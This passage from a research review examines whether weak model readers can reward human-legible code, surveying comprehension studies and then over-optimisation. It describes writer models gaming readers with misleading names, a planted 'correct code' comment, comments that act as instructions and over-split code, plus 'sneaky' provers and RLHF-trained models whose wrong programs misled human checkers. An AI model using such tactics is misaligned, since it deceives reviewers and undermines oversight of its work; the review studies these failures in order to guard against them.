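For the human data, they reused recordings that Bergum and colleagues had made for *Fixation-related potentials reveal that confusing program code elicits a late frontal positivity* (2024). Twenty-four programmers worked out what snippets do while electrodes on the scalp recorded their brain activity (EEG) and a camera tracked their eyes. They needed 12.2 seconds on average for a confusing snippet and 11.2 for a clean one. They also showed a stronger electrical response at the front of the head within about half a second of first looking at an atom. The same response occurs when people read a sentence that ends with a plausible but unexpected word.

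Abdelsalam and colleagues then checked whether the atoms with the highest perplexity also produced the strongest brain responses. Among the confusing snippets, the Spearman correlation, which compares two rankings on a scale from −1 to 1, was 0.47. This is a moderate match, with one ranking accounting for about a fifth of the variation in the other. Among the clean snippets, the correlation was 0.05, which is indistinguishable from zero.

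The researchers also searched for peaks in perplexity without giving the program the atoms' locations. The search found 64% of the atoms, and it flagged almost as many regions in the clean snippets (112) as in the confusing ones (115). Perplexity in the flagged regions correlated with the brain response in both the confusing snippets (0.37) and the clean ones (0.31). This could mean that some supposedly clean code is mildly confusing too.

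Several smaller models, including one with 1.3 billion parameters, gave very similar results, which is encouraging for a method that relies on weak readers. But there were at most 12 usable recordings for any single atom, and the programmers all had intermediate experience. The snippets were only a few lines long, so the experiment doesn't test how well readers connect distant parts of the code, as they have to in a real program.

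### Do people find surprising code harder?

In *Does Surprisal Predict Code Comprehension Difficulty?*, Casalnuovo, Devanbu and Morgan (2020) directly tested whether people understand surprising code less well, which a correlation with brain activity doesn't show. They trained a small language model on Java projects and used it to choose 64 pairs of expressions. The two expressions in each pair gave the same result, but one was more surprising to the model. For example, they rewrote `hours * 60 * 60` as `60 * hours * 60`, or added parentheses that don't change the order of the calculation.

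The analysis covered 111 people who were recruited online and had passed a short Java test. Each person worked out the result of 32 expressions and never saw both versions of a pair. The average time to answer was 21.8 seconds for the less surprising versions and 23.3 for the more surprising ones, an increase of about 7%. People also made slightly more mistakes on the more surprising versions, but the estimate was consistent with no effect on accuracy. The experiment therefore supports a small effect on speed but does not settle whether people make more errors.

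Individual pairs varied much more than the average suggests. The reordered `hours` expression, which was more surprising to the model, took people 22.5 seconds longer. In another pair, adding parentheses to a loop condition made it more surprising to the model, but people answered 26.1 seconds faster. A third pair divided 2.0 by a sample size and multiplied the result by a difference. Removing the parentheses made this expression less surprising to the model, but the share of people who got it right fell from 93.1% to 57.1%. Rewarding a writer model for predictable code would encourage it to remove those parentheses.

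*Investigating the Relationship Between Surprisal and Processing in Programming Languages* (Dodd, Reese and Morgan, 2024) looked for the effect in eye-movement recordings of 147 programmers, who each read up to two programs of 11 to 22 lines. Surprisal is the logarithm of a token's perplexity, so both measures rank tokens in the same order. Readers of ordinary prose look longer at words with high surprisal, but the programmers didn't look significantly longer at high-surprisal tokens. They were also less likely to jump back to earlier code from these tokens, the opposite of what the researchers expected. The recordings came from an existing collection with little variety in the code, so the study could have missed a small effect.

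### Is code that suits people easier for models to change?

In *Code for Machines, Not Just Humans*, Borg, Tornhill and colleagues (2026) studied editing rather than reading. They used CodeHealth, a commercial score from 1 to 10 that falls when code has features such as deeply nested logic or functions with too many arguments. Earlier work by members of the team had found that CodeHealth agrees well with human judgments of how easy code is to maintain. They took 5,000 Python solutions to programming contests, each 60 to 120 lines long and passing its tests. Half were "healthy", with a score of at least 9.

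They asked language models to refactor each program to make it easier to maintain, then ran the tests again and counted any program that failed as broken. The five mid-sized models, with about 20 to 30 billion parameters, refactored all 5,000 programs. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and the programming agent Claude Code, which cost more to run, refactored 1,000.

| Model | Broken, healthy code | Broken, unhealthy code | Relative reduction |
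|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-Coder-30B | 19.3% | 27.9% | 31% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 35.9% | 47.0% | 24% |
| GLM-4-32B | 39.9% | 50.0% | 20% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 44.3% | 59.4% | 25% |
| Granite 4.0 Small | 53.5% | 62.8% | 15% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 13.2% | 16.0% | 17% (not significant) |
| Claude Code | 3.8% | 5.2% | 27% (not significant) |

All five mid-sized models broke healthy code less often than unhealthy code, by 9 to 15 percentage points. The differences for the two Anthropic systems were in the same direction, but 1,000 programs were too few to distinguish them from chance. Claude Code also changed little, and small edits break code less often. In about two-thirds of the programs that still passed, its edits left the CodeHealth score unchanged.

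The result suggests that code structure matters to mid-sized models as well as to people, but the link is weak. Borg and colleagues used CodeHealth, perplexity and length to predict which programs would break, and the area under the ROC curve was only 0.54 to 0.57, where 0.5 is guessing. Unhealthy code may also break more often because it has more to fix. The mid-sized models raised the CodeHealth score of unhealthy programs more often, so they were probably making larger edits to them. A test that asked for the same small change to healthy and unhealthy programs would separate the effect of structure from the effect of edit size.

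No people edited these programs, and the study used CodeHealth scores in their place. The score's agreement with human judgments of maintainability is only limited support for this, since opinions about code predicted repairs no better than chance in the study by Wen and colleagues. Two of the four researchers also work for CodeScene, which sells the score. The result on structure isn't unique to CodeHealth, though. *Complexity-Aware Evaluation of LLM Comprehension* (2026) also found that models had more trouble with structurally complex functions, and no single measure of complexity was clearly the best predictor.

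Borg and colleagues also compared perplexity with CodeHealth and found no meaningful relationship. The differences between healthy and unhealthy code were tiny, and their direction varied between models. This is consistent with the findings of Abdelsalam and colleagues, who measured perplexity at particular tokens, because an average over a whole file can hide a few confusing spots. But it means a program's average perplexity is a poor guide to whether people can maintain it.

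### People and models on the same obfuscated code

The most direct comparison uses obfuscated code, which programmers deliberately make hard to read, usually to protect it from copying. Le, Nguyen and Nguyen (2026), in *Do Machines Struggle Where Humans Do?*, gave seven small models the same tasks that 50 computer science students had attempted in an earlier experiment. In each task, the models and students had to give the exact output of a Python or JavaScript function of fewer than 15 lines for a given input.

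Each of the 20 functions came in five versions. One was the original, one had meaningless names, and one had names that suggested the wrong purpose. A fourth "flattened" the control flow by cutting the function into blocks and adding code that decides which block runs next. The last combined flattening with renaming. The table shows the percentage of correct outputs for the students, split by self-reported experience, and for the two strongest models.

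| Reader | Original | Meaningless names | Misleading names | Flattened | Flattened and renamed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All students | 40.5 | 38.7 | 38.0 | 34.2 | 31.1 |
| Beginners | 34.2 | 26.7 | 26.3 | 31.4 | 23.1 |
| Intermediate | 45.1 | 43.1 | 37.5 | 32.8 | 33.3 |
| Experts | 40.5 | 44.0 | 55.6 | 40.0 | 37.5 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 63.8 | 64.2 | 51.8 | 57.0 | 56.2 |
| SmolLM3-3B | 45.0 | 44.0 | 34.2 | 37.6 | 33.0 |

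Flattening lowered the students' accuracy by 6.3 points and the two models' by 6.8 and 7.4, so students and models both seem to find it hard to follow a scattered order of execution. Misleading names lowered the students' accuracy by only 2.4 points but the models' by 12.0 and 10.8. Most of the DeepSeek model's drop came from JavaScript, where its accuracy fell from 58% to 38%, compared with 70% to 65% in Python.

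The human figures are less precise than they look in the table. The percentages are consistent with only about 130 answers for the original functions and 120 for the ones with misleading names. The standard error of the students' 2.4-point loss is therefore about 6 points, so their true loss could be as large as the models'. The experts' 15-point gain under misleading names is even less certain, because it is consistent with a change from 17 correct answers out of 42 to 15 out of 27. These "experts" were also undergraduates who had rated their own experience.

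In *What Makes Code Hard to Understand?*, Hansen, Goldstone and Lumsdaine (2013) had people predict the output of ten small Python programs. Experience usually helped, but it could hurt a lot when a program broke experienced programmers' assumptions. A model that finds the same code hard as beginners do may therefore not match experts, and vice versa.

Le and colleagues also asked whether the models found the same tasks hard as the students did. For the four models trained to reason before answering, the correlation between model and student accuracy was between 0.30 and 0.47. For the other three, two of them built for code, it was between 0.02 and 0.10. Those three rarely gave a correct answer, which left little variation to correlate, but this can't be the whole explanation, because Phi-4 Mini, a reasoning model, was right only about 4% of the time across the versions and had the highest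 correlation of all. A model's accuracy is evidently separate from how closely its difficulties match people's.

These correlations are modest. If the relationship were linear, a task one standard deviation easier for the model would on average be 0.30 to 0.47 standard deviations easier for the students. The small number of human answers adds noise, which tends to lower a correlation, so the true correlations may be higher.

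### Names, formatting and comments

Other experiments, done without human participants, confirm that models depend heavily on names. In *On the Lexical Superstition of Large Language Models for Code Comprehension*, Shen, Xi and colleagues (2026) renamed the functions and variables in a program without changing anything else, using either placeholders such as `func0` and `var1` or names from an unrelated program. The models generally did worse as the names became less informative or misleading. When asked to summarise a program with borrowed names, a model would often describe something closer to the program the names came from. Different instructions and extra training didn't eliminate either problem.

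People also rely on names. Shen and colleagues cite research in which descriptive names helped programmers find defects faster and misleading cues led them to a wrong first interpretation. A programmer who reads on may notice that the code contradicts the cue and revise that interpretation, but it is unclear how much more often people do this than models.

How much names matter depends on the reader's task. *When Names Disappear* (2025) found that they matter especially when a model has to summarise a program. In a Minesweeper game, names like `sweep` and `check_won` nearly reveal the program's purpose. A reward based on Explain could therefore favour good names far more than clear logic. Shen and colleagues found that names mattered less when a model only had to infer a variable's type and could do so from nearby code.

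Atoms of confusion, by contrast, confuse people more than they confuse models. Van de Wetering and colleagues tested ChatGPT, GitHub Copilot and Gemini on C++ code with and without atoms that are known to confuse people. The models predicted outputs just as well when the code contained a `++` inside an expression, a comma operator, or a calculation that relied on the order of operations. The clearest exception was a number written in base 8, which C++ marks with a leading zero, so `013` means 11. With that atom, ChatGPT's score fell from five correct predictions out of five to two out of five. The models' explanations of code in words were almost always right, with or without atoms.

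Van de Wetering and colleagues used only five samples per atom for these predictions, so they could easily have missed a moderate effect. Their models were also much stronger than a typical reader model. Still, if a reader model correctly interprets `3 + V1++`, a reward based on its success won't train the writer model to avoid that expression, even though people misread it.

Formatting has a similar problem. *The Hidden Cost of Readability* (2025) found that spaces, indentation and line breaks take up about 24.5% of the tokens in code, and that advanced models gain very little from them when completing a program. People depend on this layout to see which lines belong together, and misleading indentation is on the list of atoms. A writer model penalized for length could learn to drop the layout. A formatting tool can restore it automatically, but no tool can restore good names or a clear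 design as easily.

The evidence on comments comes from models that judge code. According to van de Wetering and colleagues, Moon and colleagues changed superficial features such as variable names, claims about who wrote the code, and statements that it was correct, and the models' accuracy fell by up to 26.7 percentage points. A busy reviewer might also trust a comment saying the code is correct, but this experiment didn't measure how often that happens.

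### Why a correlation may not be enough

Code can be hard for a model to predict without being hard to understand, which limits what the perplexity studies can show. A very large number in a program, for example, is almost impossible to predict but need not confuse anyone. Borg and colleagues removed the most extreme 5% or so of programs because such numbers inflated perplexity so much. Similarly, Abdelsalam and colleagues left names out of their automatic search because a name near the start of a snippet is hard to predict merely because little context comes before it.

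Predictable code can also mislead. The test `year % 4 == 0` in `is_leap_year` is so common that a model would probably predict it, but it contains the bug. Perplexity and the brain response in the EEG study both reflect how unexpected something is, given what the reader has seen before. Their agreement shows that people and models have similar expectations about code, but not that they make the same mistakes. The proposed reward depends on mistakes, so the comparison by Le and colleagues is more relevant to it, even though the correlations they found are no stronger.

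The second limit is that all of these correlations come from code that nobody had optimised for models to read. Programmers who choose accurate names often structure their code well too, so a model that relies on names tends to do well on code that people also find clear. Training could break that connection, because a writer model can improve the names without improving anything else. In the obfuscation experiment, changing only the names shifted the two strongest models' scores by 11 or 12 points.

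## How can training produce code that suits only the weak model?

Training can raise the model reader's score without making the code any clearer to people. This can happen through over-optimisation, also called Goodharting, in which training raises a score so far that it stops tracking what the developer wanted.

### How the score comes apart from its purpose

Suppose the reader's score for a program, *R*, is the sum of two parts. One part, *H*, comes from features that would also help a person, such as a clear order of steps. The other part, *Q*, comes from features that affect only this reader. Assume that the two parts vary independently across the programs the writer model might produce, and that each follows a bell curve. A program that scores *t* points above average then has, on average, this much more *H* than the average program:

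$$\frac{\sigma_H^2}{\sigma_H^2+\sigma_Q^2}\; t$$

Here σ<sub>H</sub> and σ<sub>Q</sub> are the standard deviations of the two parts. If they are equal, people get half the improvement that the score shows. If σ<sub>Q</sub> is half of σ<sub>H</sub>, they get 80%.

In this simple model people always gain something, but real training can do worse. A ten-line function can only become so clear, so *H* eventually stops rising, while training may keep finding quirks of the weak model to exploit for much longer. Some features may also raise *Q* and lower *H*, such as a page of comments that helps the weak model but makes the code harder for a person to follow. The benefit to people could therefore rise, level off and then fall while the reward keeps rising.

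### Rewarding only what convinces the verifier

Kirchner and colleagues deliberately set up training that invites over-optimisation and called it iterative Goodharting. The prover had no helpful or sneaky role. Its reward for a solution *z* to a problem *x* was the verifier's score, whether or not the answer was right:

$$R(z \mid x) = V(x, z)$$

In each round, the researchers trained the prover until its accuracy on the training problems fell below 20%. By then it had found wrong solutions that the verifier scored highly. The researchers added equal numbers of correct and incorrect solutions from every stage of that round to the verifier's training data, then started again.

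As the rounds went on, the prover generally needed more training steps before its accuracy collapsed, and some verifiers became robust enough to prevent a collapse within 8,000 steps. The researchers also attacked these verifiers with provers trained on the role-based rewards. Later verifiers sometimes resisted those attacks better, but not always, so part of what they had learned applied only to the kind of attack they had seen.

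In the flawed pilot, contractors didn't become significantly better at judging the solutions over these rounds. A verifier can evidently become harder to fool without any clear sign that people find the solutions easier to check.

Some text that convinces a verifier would convince almost no human. In the role-based game, one high-scoring wrong solution was to a problem about Alex, who makes 120 glasses of lemonade and sells 60% of them. The solution contains speculation about why Alex sells lemonade and a claim that women who sell it often have lots of family members, but no calculation showing that 48 glasses remain.

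Anyone watching the accuracy figures could see iterative Goodharting fail. A legibility reward given only to programs that pass their hidden tests would make the problem harder to notice. The pass rate could stay high while the code became harder for people to follow, and the developer would see only a rising reward.

### What it might look like in code

The snippets below are invented, and they illustrate predictions about what training might produce. In the first, a comment does the reader's work:

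```python
def f(y):
    # Leap years divide by 4, except century years that don't divide by 400.
    return (y & (3 if y % 25 else 15)) == 0
```

The weak model can predict the output for any year from the comment alone. It can also describe the function or rewrite it for another calendar without working out the binary arithmetic. Drawing the test inputs after the writer model has finished doesn't prevent this, because the comment gives a general rule. A true comment helps people too, but anyone checking that the code follows the rule still has to work out the same opaque line, and the writer model gets no reward for simplifying it.

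A name can also promise something that the code doesn't do:

```python
def unique_in_order(items):
    return list(set(items))
```

The function removes duplicates, but a Python set doesn't keep its items in their original order. In the standard version of Python, the list `[3, 1, 2, 1]` comes back as `[1, 2, 3]` instead of `[3, 1, 2]`. If the hidden tests contain only short lists of small numbers in ascending order, the function passes them all. In the Explain task, a reader that relies on the function's name will report that it keeps the order. The second model will then write a function that does keep the order and passes every test, so the writer model earns full reward despite the false name. The Predict task would catch the error if the developer draws a list that isn't already in ascending order. Given `[3, 1, 2, 1]`, the same reader would answer `[3, 1, 2]` and fail.

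A third possibility is code split into pieces that are trivial one at a time. This version of the online shop's function gives the same totals as the earlier ones:

```python
def pick(flag, a, b): return a if flag else b
def is_large(s): return s > 10000
def is_small(s): return s < 5000
def tenth(s): return s // 10
def discount(s): return pick(is_large(s), tenth(s), 0)
def shipping(s): return pick(is_small(s), 500, 0)
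def less(a, b): return a - b
def plus(a, b): return a + b

def order_total(items):
    s = sum(price * quantity for price, quantity in items)
    return plus(less(s, discount(s)), shipping(s))
```

A weak model that has to explain or predict one function at a time would do very well here. A person who wants to know what a customer pays has to jump between nine functions and remember what each returned. Splitting code can help people, but in the study of repaired competition programs, mechanical splits helped less than well-chosen ones. A developer can reduce the risk of producing code that suits only the weak model by asking it about the whole program. Even then, the model has all nine functions in its input at once and doesn't have to scroll.

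Finally, the writer model could find wording that happens to raise one model's score. *Don't Judge Code by Its Cover* (Moon, Hwang and colleagues, 2025) tested six model judges on human-written solutions to beginner contest problems, with 200 correct and 200 wrong programs in each of five languages. The researchers made misleading changes that didn't affect the programs' behaviour. Replacing variable names with 24 random letters raised the share of wrong Python programs that Claude 3.5 Sonnet accepted from 19.3% to 31.0%. Adding eight unused functions raised the share that Gemini 2.0 Flash accepted from 36.5% to 53.4%. Most people would probably find both kinds of program harder to read.

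The comment "correct code" at the top of the program had the most consistent effect. The table shows the results for Python. The last column is the score suggested earlier for the Verify task, which is the share of correct programs accepted minus the share of wrong ones accepted.

| Judge | Accepts correct programs | Accepts wrong programs | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 84.7% → 92.2% | 36.9% → 49.0% | 47.8 → 43.2 |
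| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 79.7% → 88.1% | 36.5% → 48.2% | 43.2 → 39.9 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 64.2% → 82.8% | 19.3% → 34.7% | 44.9 → 48.1 |
| LLaMA-3.1-70B | 49.0% → 83.3% | 16.5% → 41.9% | 32.5 → 41.4 |

Subtracting the result for wrong programs removes most, but not all, of the benefit of such a comment, since a faulty copy carries the same comment as the original. LLaMA was the strictest judge at the start, and the comment moved it towards a better balance. The difference between its results for correct and wrong programs also rose by 2.5 to 5.1 points in C++, Java and JavaScript, while GPT-4o's fell in all three. With 200 programs of each kind, any single change of this size could be chance. Still, a writer model could plausibly benefit from an unsupported claim of correctness when its reader rejects too much good code, as small judges often do.

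Moon and colleagues inserted these features by hand, so their results show that the weakness exists, but not that training would produce code that exploits it. Telling the judge to write test cases first helped only partly. For Gemini on Python programs, the comment then raised acceptance of wrong programs by 6.7 points instead of 11.7, but the judge also became less accurate on programs without misleading features.

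Text outside the code can also affect how a model judges it. *Bias in the Loop* (Zhao, Esmaeili and Fard, 2026) kept the code fixed and changed only the instructions around it. One distracting addition lowered a GPT-based judge's accuracy at choosing the better set of unit tests from 77.5% to 62.5%. A model reader receives its instructions and the program as one stream of text, so a writer model might learn to write comments that act like instructions.

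### Wrong programs that people accepted

Training against a weak check can also mislead people directly. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) studied reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which rewards a model for outputs that people approve of. They had too few human ratings of programs to train on, so they imitated human approval with a simple rule. Evaluators in a pilot had checked each program with an average of 2.4 simple tests, so the reward was 1 if a program passed the two simplest tests for its problem and 0 otherwise. The rule's correlation with the evaluators' judgments was 0.59, close to the correlation of 0.63 between the evaluators themselves.

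The researchers started from a 7-billion-parameter code model that they had trained to imitate the reference solutions to APPS problems. Ten students with Python experience judged programs that the model wrote for 250 problems, before and after reinforcement learning. The students had ten minutes per program, could write and run their own tests, and earned more for correct judgments. They didn't know which model had written each program.

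The students approved 14.3 percentage points more programs after the model was trained, although the share of correct programs had barely changed. Their error rate rose from 31.3% to 45.7%. On problems that both models got wrong, they approved 29.6% of the programs before training and 47.9% after. They spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs, 558 seconds compared with 540, so carelessness probably doesn't explain the extra errors. Nine of the ten students made more errors, but with so few people the increase was only just statistically significant (p = 0.049).

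The trained model's wrong programs had fewer helper functions and more complicated logic. The students struggled to follow them, so they relied on running tests. Each student wrote three to five tests, and the programs often passed them all. For one problem, the untrained model's program passed 58.3% of the full set of tests and the trained model's passed 26.8%. The students found the error in the untrained model's program because it was in a clearly separated function, but they accepted the trained model's program.

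This experiment had no model reader, so it doesn't test a legibility reward. The writer model wasn't penalized for unreadable code, whereas a reader that had to modify these programs would probably have struggled and lowered the reward. The result is more relevant to the correctness check. When Wen and colleagues rewarded a program only if it passed all its tests, which averaged about 34 per problem, correctness improved and the rise in wrongly accepted programs was much smaller.

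The size of the effect is in doubt. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026) found in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* that the training code cut off the descriptions of about a third of the programming problems. It also limited each program to 384 tokens, which may have encouraged dense code. They found worse faults in a parallel experiment on questions about long stories, where the model usually saw too little of the story to know the answer. When they supplied the full stories, used a newer model and changed the instructions, training raised accuracy from 49% to 72%, and the reward no longer rose at the expense of accuracy.

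Chandna and colleagues didn't rerun the programming experiment or any of the human evaluations, and they would be somewhat surprised if the cut-off text explained most of the programming result. The original researchers replied that they designed the flaws in the reward to imitate limited human supervision, and that popular training software often cuts off long text. The programming result is still a credible example of what a weak check can do, but its numbers may be too high.

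### Learning who wrote the program

In the prover-verifier game, the verifier may also learn from its training data to recognise which role wrote a solution instead of looking for errors. Suppose half the programs in that data are correct, and the helpful role wrote 95% of the correct ones while the sneaky role wrote 90% of the wrong ones. A verifier that can tell the roles apart, perhaps because only the helpful one writes comments in full sentences, is then right 92.5% of the time without checking any code.

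A verifier that approves code for being in the helpful prover's style would be useless on the programs that matter, which are the ones the released model writes. A developer releases only the helpful prover, and its mistakes come in the same style as its correct programs, so the verifier would approve both. Meanwhile, the helpful prover would earn reward for its style, which might be pure habit.

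Kirchner and colleagues suspect that solutions stop helping to make the verifier robust once a very small model can use surface features to tell the roles apart. They therefore advise designers of such games to check whether the reward makes the roles diverge early. The small classifier they used for this would also work for code.

Another test uses only the helpful prover's solutions. For each problem, the researchers took equal numbers of correct and incorrect solutions and recorded how often the one the verifier scored highest was correct. The verifier can't do well on this test by recognising the prover's role, because the role is the same for every solution. In the main experiment, the verifier's top-scored solution was correct more often as the rounds went on, which is good evidence that the later verifiers had learned something about correctness.

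A reward without a sneaky role can have the same fault. If a developer fine-tunes a reader on programs with planted bugs, and the tool that plants them also changes the spacing or deletes comments, the reader can learn to detect those changes instead of the bugs. Running every program through the same formatter before training would remove the simplest clues, such as spacing.

### Checks and their blind spots

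| Check | What it can catch | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Strip comments and rename identifiers | Comments and names that supply the answer | Bad structure, and whether the names were true |
| Score with a held-out reader from another model family | Habits that suit only the training reader | Weaknesses that most models share |
| Retrain the reader on code that fooled it | Tricks that earlier training found | New tricks |
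| Pay only for code that passes hidden tests | Wrong programs that the tests expose | Untested bugs, and correct code that people can't follow |

To run the stripping check, a developer deletes the comments, replaces function and variable names with placeholders, and has the reader attempt the same tasks again. Some drop in success is normal because good names help everyone, so it is more informative to compare the results with those for code the writer model produced before training. Suppose that before training the reader succeeded on 50% of tasks with the original code and 40% with the stripped code, and that after training it succeeded on 80% and 42%. Nearly all of the improvement then came from names and comments. The developer still has to check whether these were accurate, for example by seeing whether the reader's wrong predictions are what someone would expect from the names alone.

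Rewarding the writer model only for the reader's success on stripped code would give it no reason to choose good names. Using stripping as a test, or rewarding success on both versions, is safer. The choice of placeholders also matters, because long random names made the judges more lenient in experiments by Moon and colleagues.

A held-out reader plays no part in the reward. If its success stops rising while the training reader's continues to climb, the writer model is probably adapting to the training reader, and the developer has a reason to stop. The held-out reader should come from a different model family than both the writer model and the training reader. Zhao and colleagues list a preference for one's own output among the known biases of model judges, and related models may share other habits. But even a reader from a different family can make the same mistakes as the training reader.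 The comment "correct code" made all four judges in the table accept more wrong programs, although the judges came from several companies. If the developer consults the held-out reader after every small change, its quirks will also start to influence which version of the writer model the developer keeps.

In iterative Goodharting, retraining the verifiers on programs that fooled them made them more robust. Retraining the reader this way suits the Verify task, where it has to resist deception, but could backfire for Modify. A reader trained on the writer model's code will get used to that model's peculiar style and succeed with it more often, which would weaken the pressure to write clearly. The developer could limit this by training the reader on code from many sources.

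The correctness gate is only as strong as its tests, as Wen and colleagues' experiment showed through the difference between two tests and a full set. The gate alone does not make code more legible.

The nine-function version of `order_total` could pass all four checks. It has no comments, its names are accurate, it gives the right totals, and a model from another family could probably trace it as easily as the training reader. Only a test with people would show whether they find it tiresome to follow.

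## How weak should the model reader be?

Kirchner and colleagues tested verifiers ranging from one ten-thousandth of the prover's size to the same size. Their training worked well only in the middle of that range. This gives developers a starting point for choosing a model reader, but size is a rough measure of what a model can do with code.

### Too small and too large

Size here means the compute used in a model's initial training, before the game begins. Compute is roughly the number of parameters times the amount of training text. If a developer cuts both by the same factor, a model with a thousandth of the compute has about a thirtieth of the parameters.

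| Verifier's compute relative to the prover's | Verifier | Helpful prover |
|---|---|---|
| 1/10,000 | Training was unstable | Weak, with degenerate solutions |
| 1/1,000 to about 1/63 | Grew harder to fool over the rounds | Grew more accurate over the rounds |
| Equal | Did not grow harder to fool | Accurate, but hard to read |

One solution written for the smallest verifier is for a problem that asks the age of Shawna's father, and the correct answer is 45. The solution keeps repeating a line about defining "some useful concepts", then gives 3 × 5 as 190 and the final answer as 385 dollars.

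The researchers suggest that such a small verifier may be unable to check a solution at all. Its scores would then have little to do with correctness, and the prover would learn to write whatever raised them. They suspect that the sneaky prover can simulate the mistakes of a verifier its own size, because the two models are so alike. An equally capable verifier also puts little pressure on the helpful prover to write clearly.

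They warn that poor hyperparameters, the settings chosen before training, might also explain the failures. The main setting they adjusted was the share of the verifier's training solutions that came from each earlier round. They tuned it using a verifier with 1/1,000 of the prover's compute, then reused it for the other sizes. Some of the middle range's advantage may therefore come from better tuning.

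The sweep also provides little evidence about which verifier size is best for people. The main human test used only the 1/1,000 verifier. The equal-sized verifier was used only in the flawed pilot with 10 contractors. The pilot's prover trained for a fixed 8,000 steps per round, while the main test's prover stopped training as soon as the sneaky role succeeded. The stable range covers a sixteenfold difference in compute, and the experiment can't show whether solutions from one end are easier for people to check than those from the other.

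Developers who use open models may also end up outside the range. Kim and Lee's verifier had about a fifth of their prover's compute, judging by parameter counts and assuming that both trained on the same amount of text. Kirchner and colleagues describe no results for their main reward at that ratio, which falls between their largest stable verifier and one equal in size to the prover. Kim and Lee's game still ran for several rounds, which suggests that the workable range may extend to larger verifiers.

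### Larger verifiers were harder to fool

Kirchner and colleagues also varied the verifier's size when they attacked it with purely sneaky provers. They gave the attackers one of three rewards: SRC, CGC, or the verifier's score alone. An attacker using SRC or CGC counted as successful when 95% of its solutions were wrong and those wrong solutions scored as highly as the helpful prover's correct ones. An attacker rewarded only for the score counted as successful when its accuracy fell below 20%.

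Verifiers with 1/100 of the prover's compute resisted every attack after the first round (round 0), for up to 8,000 training steps. Both the SRC attackers and those rewarded only for the score could exploit verifiers with 1/1,000 of the prover's compute until round 4. Iterative Goodharting showed a similar trend. Larger verifiers needed fewer rounds to become robust, up to 1/100 of the prover's compute.

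Larger verifiers are harder to deceive, which is a reason to choose one near the top of the stable range. But on grade-school problems, they might resist deception partly by solving the problem themselves. A developer could test for this by giving the verifier only the final answer and seeing how much its accuracy drops.

For code, it makes more sense to define weakness by what the reader can do with and without the program. Suppose three candidate readers attempt the same set of changes, first from scratch and then starting from clear code by an experienced programmer. These figures are invented:

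| Reader | From scratch | With clear code | Room for a legibility reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2% | 6% | 4 points |
| B | 15% | 70% | 55 points |
| C | 88% | 96% | 8 points |

Reader B is the useful one, whatever its size, because reader A is too weak to benefit from clear code and reader C barely needs it. The developer would have to repeat the measurement for each reader task and each level of difficulty, because the same model could be reader B on short functions and reader A on large projects.

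### The same size, very different readers

Yeltekin (2026), in *Can LLMs Simulate Novice Programmers' Misconceptions?*, gave 13 models short programs like those in first-year programming exams. On 27 questions where the models had to state the output without seeing any options, Qwen2.5 7B got 17 right and OLMo-3 7B got 26, though both have about 7 billion parameters. The sample is small, but the nine-question gap is large enough to take seriously.

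*How Robustly do LLMs Understand Execution Semantics?* (Spiess, Devanbu and Barr, 2026) reports a similar spread on 684 short Python functions. Qwen2.5 Instruct 7B correctly predicted 40.9% of the outputs, and a DeepSeek-R1 model of the same size correctly predicted 65.1%. When the researchers changed the inputs, GPT-5 Nano, which OpenAI sells as a smaller and cheaper model, scored 96.6%, against 79.6% for the flagship GPT-5.2.

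The same model can be a weak or a strong reader, depending on how the developer runs it. *Evaluating Exact Output and Checkpoint-State Prediction in Real Programs* tested Qwen3.8-27B with reasoning switched on and off. On the shorter inputs, the model correctly predicted 82.0% of outputs with reasoning and 12.2% without. Instructions also matter. When Le and colleagues first asked Phi-4 Mini for only the output of 20 functions, it got none right. When they told it to simulate the code line by line and showed it a worked example, it got 13 right.

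Training can also make a reader stronger at one task but not another. *Evaluating Exact Output and Checkpoint-State Prediction in Real Programs* describes an experiment in which Meta trained an 8-billion-parameter model on records of Python programs as they ran. The model's accuracy at predicting outputs rose from 44.6% to 73.9%. After further training, it scored 18.4% on SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real software repairs, compared with 18.6% without those records. A developer who chose this model as a weak reader for Modify could find it a strong reader for Predict.

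### Weak in different ways from people

People and small models both make mistakes when they trace code, but small models also make some that few programmers would. *L0-Reasoning Bench* (2025) found that small models sometimes misjudge expressions as simple as `10 == 10`, and then follow the wrong branch of an "if" statement. *A Tool for In-depth Analysis of Code Execution Reasoning of Large Language Models* (2025) found that models, especially smaller open ones, handle conditions better than loops and struggle with nested constructs.

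The number of steps a program takes also matters. Spiess and colleagues counted the decisions a program makes as it runs, including each time a loop checks whether to continue. Average accuracy across their 14 models was 58.5% when a program made at most one decision and 33.7% when it made more than 27. In *Evaluating Exact Output and Checkpoint-State Prediction in Real Programs*, one program loops over a string of 1,002 characters, and the models had to give the values of three variables halfway through. Qwen3.8-27B was right on 16.5% of all tasks of this kind, even with reasoning switched on.

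Larger models sometimes have these problems too. *Can Large Language Models Reason About Complex Execution Paths?* (2025) found that the strongest models did not clearly beat weaker ones on paths with more than 50 branch conditions, and that accuracy was mostly below 40%. In a small manual review of 90 traces from nine models, *CoCoNUT* (2025) found that most kinds of error were spread evenly across model sizes. So a developer can't assume that a smaller model is just a worse version of a larger one.

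None of these studies asked people to trace the same programs. Programmers would also struggle to follow 1,002 repetitions in their heads, but they would probably look for a pattern or run the code.

Memory also seems to work differently in models than in people. Le and colleagues asked models to keep an unrelated piece of information in mind while predicting a program's output, and this barely affected their accuracy. They conclude that the models fail at following the execution rather than at retaining information. The memory test was light, but the result fits how models read, with the whole program in view at once.

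Many models accept 200,000 tokens of input or more, roughly 20,000 lines of code at ten tokens a line, but they don't necessarily use it well. *AOCI* (2026) cites a study of 18 leading models whose performance fell as the input grew, and later work found the same decline even when the input contained everything the task required. *LoCoBench-Agent* (2025), a benchmark of long software tasks, found that models with room for a million tokens did not significantly outperform those with room for 200,000. These results mostly concern strong models, so they are only indirect evidence about small ones. Still, a model that uses a long file imperfectly may cope with it better than a programmer who can see 50 lines at a time.

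Small models may also have learned more libraries than any one programmer, because they trained on so much code. A writer model could exploit this by replacing a five-line loop with a call to an obscure library function. The model reader would have fewer steps to trace and might have learned what the function does, but many people would have to look it up.

### Several readers at once

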